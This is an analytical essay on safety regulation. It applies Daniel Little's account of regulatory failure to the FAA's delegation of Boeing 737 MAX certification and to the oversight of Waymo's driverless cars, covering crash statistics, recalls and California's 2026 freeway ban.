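Governments delegate because they cannot match the industry's staff or knowledge. Boeing pays engineers more than the FAA can, and its employees know their own aircraft. Regulators in other countries delegate too. Brookings points out that other American agencies do the same, and that slaughterhouse employees, for instance, now carry out parts of hog inspection.

The safety record also counts in delegation's favour. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death. Little quotes Perrow's claim that almost every major industrial accident has involved regulatory failure or deregulation, but counting only accidents leaves out the flights that landed safely under the same arrangements. The airlines' record is also inconclusive, because it excludes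 foreign carriers, which operated both MAX aircraft that crashed, and because many of the airliners flying in those years predated the 2005 programme.

The risk of being held responsible for a crash did not protect the MAX, although some analysts argue that it gives manufacturers every reason to be careful, because crashes tend to come soon after the mistake and investigators find out who was responsible. The Southwest contract suggests a reason. The cost of simulator training was definite and immediate, while a crash was a possibility that Boeing had played down in its own analysis.

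The international panel took a middle position. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes its view that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is adequately involved. The FAA was meant to review new or safety-critical features itself and delegate routine ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. But it relied on Boeing's descriptions to decide which features needed its attention, and Boeing had described MCAS as an addition to an existing system. This reliance is a more serious weakness than the number of delegated tasks, because a company can reduce scrutiny by making a new feature sound routine.

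Little's argument is therefore strong against delegation by an agency that cannot check what it is told. He does not show that the FAA should do all the work itself, or claim that it could. He ends the October post by asking what form of oversight would make an industry safer, and says that problems of expertise, funding and industry resistance would remain even if politicians stopped favouring deregulation.

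Three unions representing FAA staff saw the weakness in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They objected to a plan to move resources from checking designs to auditing them after certification, warning that the audits would probably miss unsafe features and that aircraft would carry passengers in the meantime. The unions had jobs to protect, but they made a specific prediction before the crashes, which is rare among the evidence for Little's account.

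### Boeing's powers since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. It required Boeing to correct faults including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser (FAA, 2020). Pilots also had to train on MCAS failures in a simulator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA, which they had not been required to do when the representatives kept quiet.

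The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each newly built aircraft is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and, because of poor production quality, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing kept its wider authority to act for the FAA, and the agency renewed that authority in 2025 for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, as the FAA (2025) announced. After both had made similar findings for eight months, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue the certificates for all its MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency has also raised the production limit it imposed after a panel flew off a MAX in mid-air in January 2024, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

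Comparing alternate weeks was a sensible test, although Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their findings with its own. It was a test of production, and Airways notes that the decision covers individual new aircraft, not the certification of their design. Even if inspectors had found every MAX in 2018 built exactly as designed, MCAS would still have been dangerous. The return of these powers is therefore not evidence that delegation now works for the design of new software.

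### From aircraft to cars

Little does not mention self-driving cars in any of the three posts. The clearest parallel to the MAX is a test car with a safety driver. Boeing and Uber both relied on a person as the last safeguard, and both had evidence that this person might not act in time. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB found that the crews, facing several alarms at once, had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, told Congress that a display should have shown pilots when MCAS engaged and what it was doing to the aircraft. Uber's software likewise did not alert Vasquez when it delayed braking. However, she was not watching the road, while the MAX pilots were struggling with a system that their manual did not mention. A car with nobody at the wheel removes this problem because it has no driver to misunderstand the software.

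Little's argument about delegation is harder to apply to cars. The FAA had to approve the MAX before it could carry passengers, so it could decide how much of the checking to leave to Boeing. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the road regulator has no approval process to delegate. A carmaker's engineers still face the conflict of interest that worried Little. Congress imposed a duty of disclosure on aircraft manufacturers, and extending a similar duty to carmakers would be easier than copying the FAA's whole certification system, but the road regulator would need engineers who could understand the disclosures.

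## Oversight of driverless vehicles, tested on Waymo in 2026

Little does not appear to have written about self-driving cars since his 2014 remarks on crowded expressways, which did not propose how to regulate the cars. *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (Little, 2023) concerns truthfulness more than physical safety. In it, he complained that the chatbot had invented reviews of one of his books and worried that a journalist might print fictitious quotations from Vladimir Putin.

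A November 2019 post on Understanding Society about hospital record software comes closer. Hospitals adopted electronic records partly to prevent medication errors, but the software can introduce other errors, such as attaching test results to the wrong patient. Little still called the records an important step forward. He wanted their designers to look for possible failures in advance and investigate errors afterwards. He might take the same view of driverless cars, but applying his ideas about oversight to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is again an inference.

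### What Little asks of companies and regulators

Little thinks that a company running a dangerous operation needs someone whose only interest is safety. In *Empowering the safety officer?*, posted on his blog Understanding Society in 2018, he argues that managers responsible for schedules and costs tend to give safety too little weight, so the safety officer should be outside the normal chain of command and have the power to stop work. He believes such an officer would probably have delayed the Challenger launch until the weather warmed up. He also reports on the blog that a panel BP commissioned after the Texas City explosion found no high-ranking leader for process safety in the company's refining business.

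Little also reports that surgical teams make fewer serious errors when every member can halt an operation, but he does not recommend this everywhere. Nuclear workers have caused accidents by improvising, so he would have a nuclear plant's safety officer check that staff follow set procedures. Neither model fully suits a driverless fleet. Stopping a car may be safe at the kerb but dangerous on a freeway, so anyone who can halt the fleet also needs a plan for where the cars will stop.

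Little writes more about how regulators fail than about how to build a good one. In Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), he follows Perrow in blaming the power of the regulated industries, which lobby legislators and find sympathetic officials at the top of the agencies. Understanding Society's *Testing the NRC* (2019), which draws on a book by the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum and two co-authors, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has good technical staff but that its five commissioners resist costly measures the industry opposes. In March 2013, two years after the Fukushima disaster, they voted 3–2 to delay requiring filters that would limit the release of radiation in an accident and cost about $15 million each. The agency had the expertise Little wants in a regulator, but its leaders were not independent enough to act on it.

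Public interest in a hazard usually fades while the industry keeps lobbying, so Little looks partly outside government, putting more hope in campaigning organisations and investigative journalists to counter the industry's influence. He also admires the NTSB, and in September 2019 he credited its investigations with an important part of the improvement in air safety over fifty years. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes much the same point. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and Little saw the same difficulty in the Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on it. He asked whether companies could carry on as before after the Chemical Safety Board's reports.

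### Self-certification and the NTSB's recommendations

NHTSA sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the agency mostly deals with defects after sale, by investigating them and ordering recalls. States license human drivers, and some also require permits for driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy them, and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers.

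After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety assessment, which had been voluntary, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and to have a group of experts judge each application. It also asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge the other states to do the same. Mind Matters (2019) quoted NTSB member Jennifer Homendy complaining that NHTSA had put technology ahead of saving lives.

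NHTSA only partly followed the NTSB's recommendations. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but this provides information after a crash, and the NTSB had wanted evidence before testing. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme for reviewing developers' safety practices. Participation would be voluntary, so even in full operation the programme would not meet the NTSB's request for a requirement. Arizona's 2021 law on driverless cars still relied on a written statement from the company. California already had permits before the NTSB reported, so its stricter system owes little to the recommendations.

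Little's admiration for the NTSB therefore needs qualifying. The FAA can refuse to approve an aircraft until the board's findings are addressed, but NHTSA does not approve vehicles and did not create the closest equivalent when the board asked it to.

### Waymo's record

In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) had called the safety advantages "aspirational" and unproven, but that judgement is out of date for injuries.

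Waymo did the analysis itself, and estimating how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets is hard because people do not report every minor crash and some roads are more dangerous than others. But if Waymo has 18 injury crashes for every 100 it expects of human drivers, the human estimate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

Deaths are much rarer, so the evidence on them is weaker. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have about a 5% chance of none. A fleet that drove that far without a death would meet the standard. Waymo has driven about 275 million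 miles, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The crash was not Waymo's fault, but a simple count of deaths includes it, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the 270 million miles must come largely from slower roads. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

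Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they do not appear in the injury statistics, and a federal order that covers only crashes would not bring them to NHTSA's attention. Little's principles in *Empowering the safety officer?* include investigating near misses without blame and sharing safety information with the industry and the public. A duty to report near misses would be a modest way to apply these principles to driverless cars.

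Carscoops (2026) reported later that month, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Self-certification normally deals with defects through recalls, so the cars are already on the road when the correction begins.

### Whether stricter oversight would cost lives

If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, rules that slow their adoption could lead to more deaths. Brookings estimates that 42,795 people died on American roads in 2022. If driverless cars could prevent half of these deaths, delaying their general adoption by a year would result in more than 21,000 avoidable deaths. Regulators may also be biased towards delay, because people will blame them for a death in a car they approved but seldom for deaths that a quicker approval would have prevented.

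Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes, a figure from a 2015 NHTSA study. The study recorded the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and NHTSA warned readers not to treat this as the cause. Using the figure to explain crashes means looking no further than the person nearest the accident, which Little complains that many inquiries do. Waymo's crash record is far better evidence in favor of its cars.

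The harm from a delay depends on how many cars it keeps off the road. Human drivers average about three or four deaths per 270 million miles, so barring Waymo from driving that distance would have led to at most about that many additional deaths, along with a larger number of injuries. The harm becomes very large only if oversight holds back millions of cars for years.

Human driving could also become safer in the meantime. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Congress that people can achieve better driving outcomes without automation. Koopman (2023) pointed to safety features such as automatic emergency braking, which would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

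In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes a critic who compares carmakers with drug companies. A company whose cancer drug harms people in a trial cannot escape the rules by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. This comparison is a good reason to hold Waymo to rules no matter how safe its cars are on average, but it does not justify keeping the cars on trial indefinitely, since withholding an effective drug also does harm. Schneier finds both sides compelling.

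An average can also hide a fault that every car shares. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, while the same software error can affect a whole fleet. In his post on hospital software, Little recalls the Therac-25, a radiation machine that worked thousands of times before it began giving patients excessive doses in 1985 because of a minor software flaw. In a much milder case, a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions across the city. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. A precaution that was sensible for one car blocked streets when many cars took it together, which is close to what worried Little in 2014.

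Nobody can estimate the risk of a severe shared failure from past cases if there have been none. Nuclear regulators face the same problem and estimate the risk by combining failure rates for many parts of a plant with estimates of the harm each failure would do. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) discusses this method. Such calculations can mislead. In *Testing the NRC*, Little reports Lochbaum's observation that simulations of the Fukushima accident gave different results with different programs, and sometimes when different people used the same program. A regulator that accepted simulations as evidence of a car's safety would need engineers who could challenge them.

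On his blog, Safe Autonomy, Koopman lists several requirements besides matching human drivers on average, including that the cars should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. Most of the evidence on this point favours Waymo. Its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano (2025), compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. But in the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. The company issued a recall that December. Children getting off a bus are a tiny fraction of all pedestrians, so the danger to them could grow considerably without much changing the overall pedestrian figure.

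A low crash rate may also be weak evidence of how well a company is managing its risks now. Little cites a paper by the nuclear commission's advisory committee on the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where staff discovered severe corrosion of the reactor vessel's head only when a major accident was possibly imminent. The committee asked whether regulators had to wait for something so serious before they learned that a plant's safety culture had decayed. Waymo's freeway incidents were far less serious, and the nationwide pause is evidence that someone at the company can stop part of the service. But California had acted before the pause. To judge Waymo's safety culture, a regulator would need to know who inside the company had seen the problem earlier and whether that person had the authority to halt the rides.

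The freeway ban shows that stricter oversight need not delay driverless vehicles everywhere. California barred the cars from freeways, where they had performed badly, but let them continue on city streets, where a week later they were still giving more than half a million rides a week. Some passengers may have switched to human drivers for freeway trips, leading to more injuries, but Waymo's safety record comes largely from slower roads and is a poor basis for estimating how many more.
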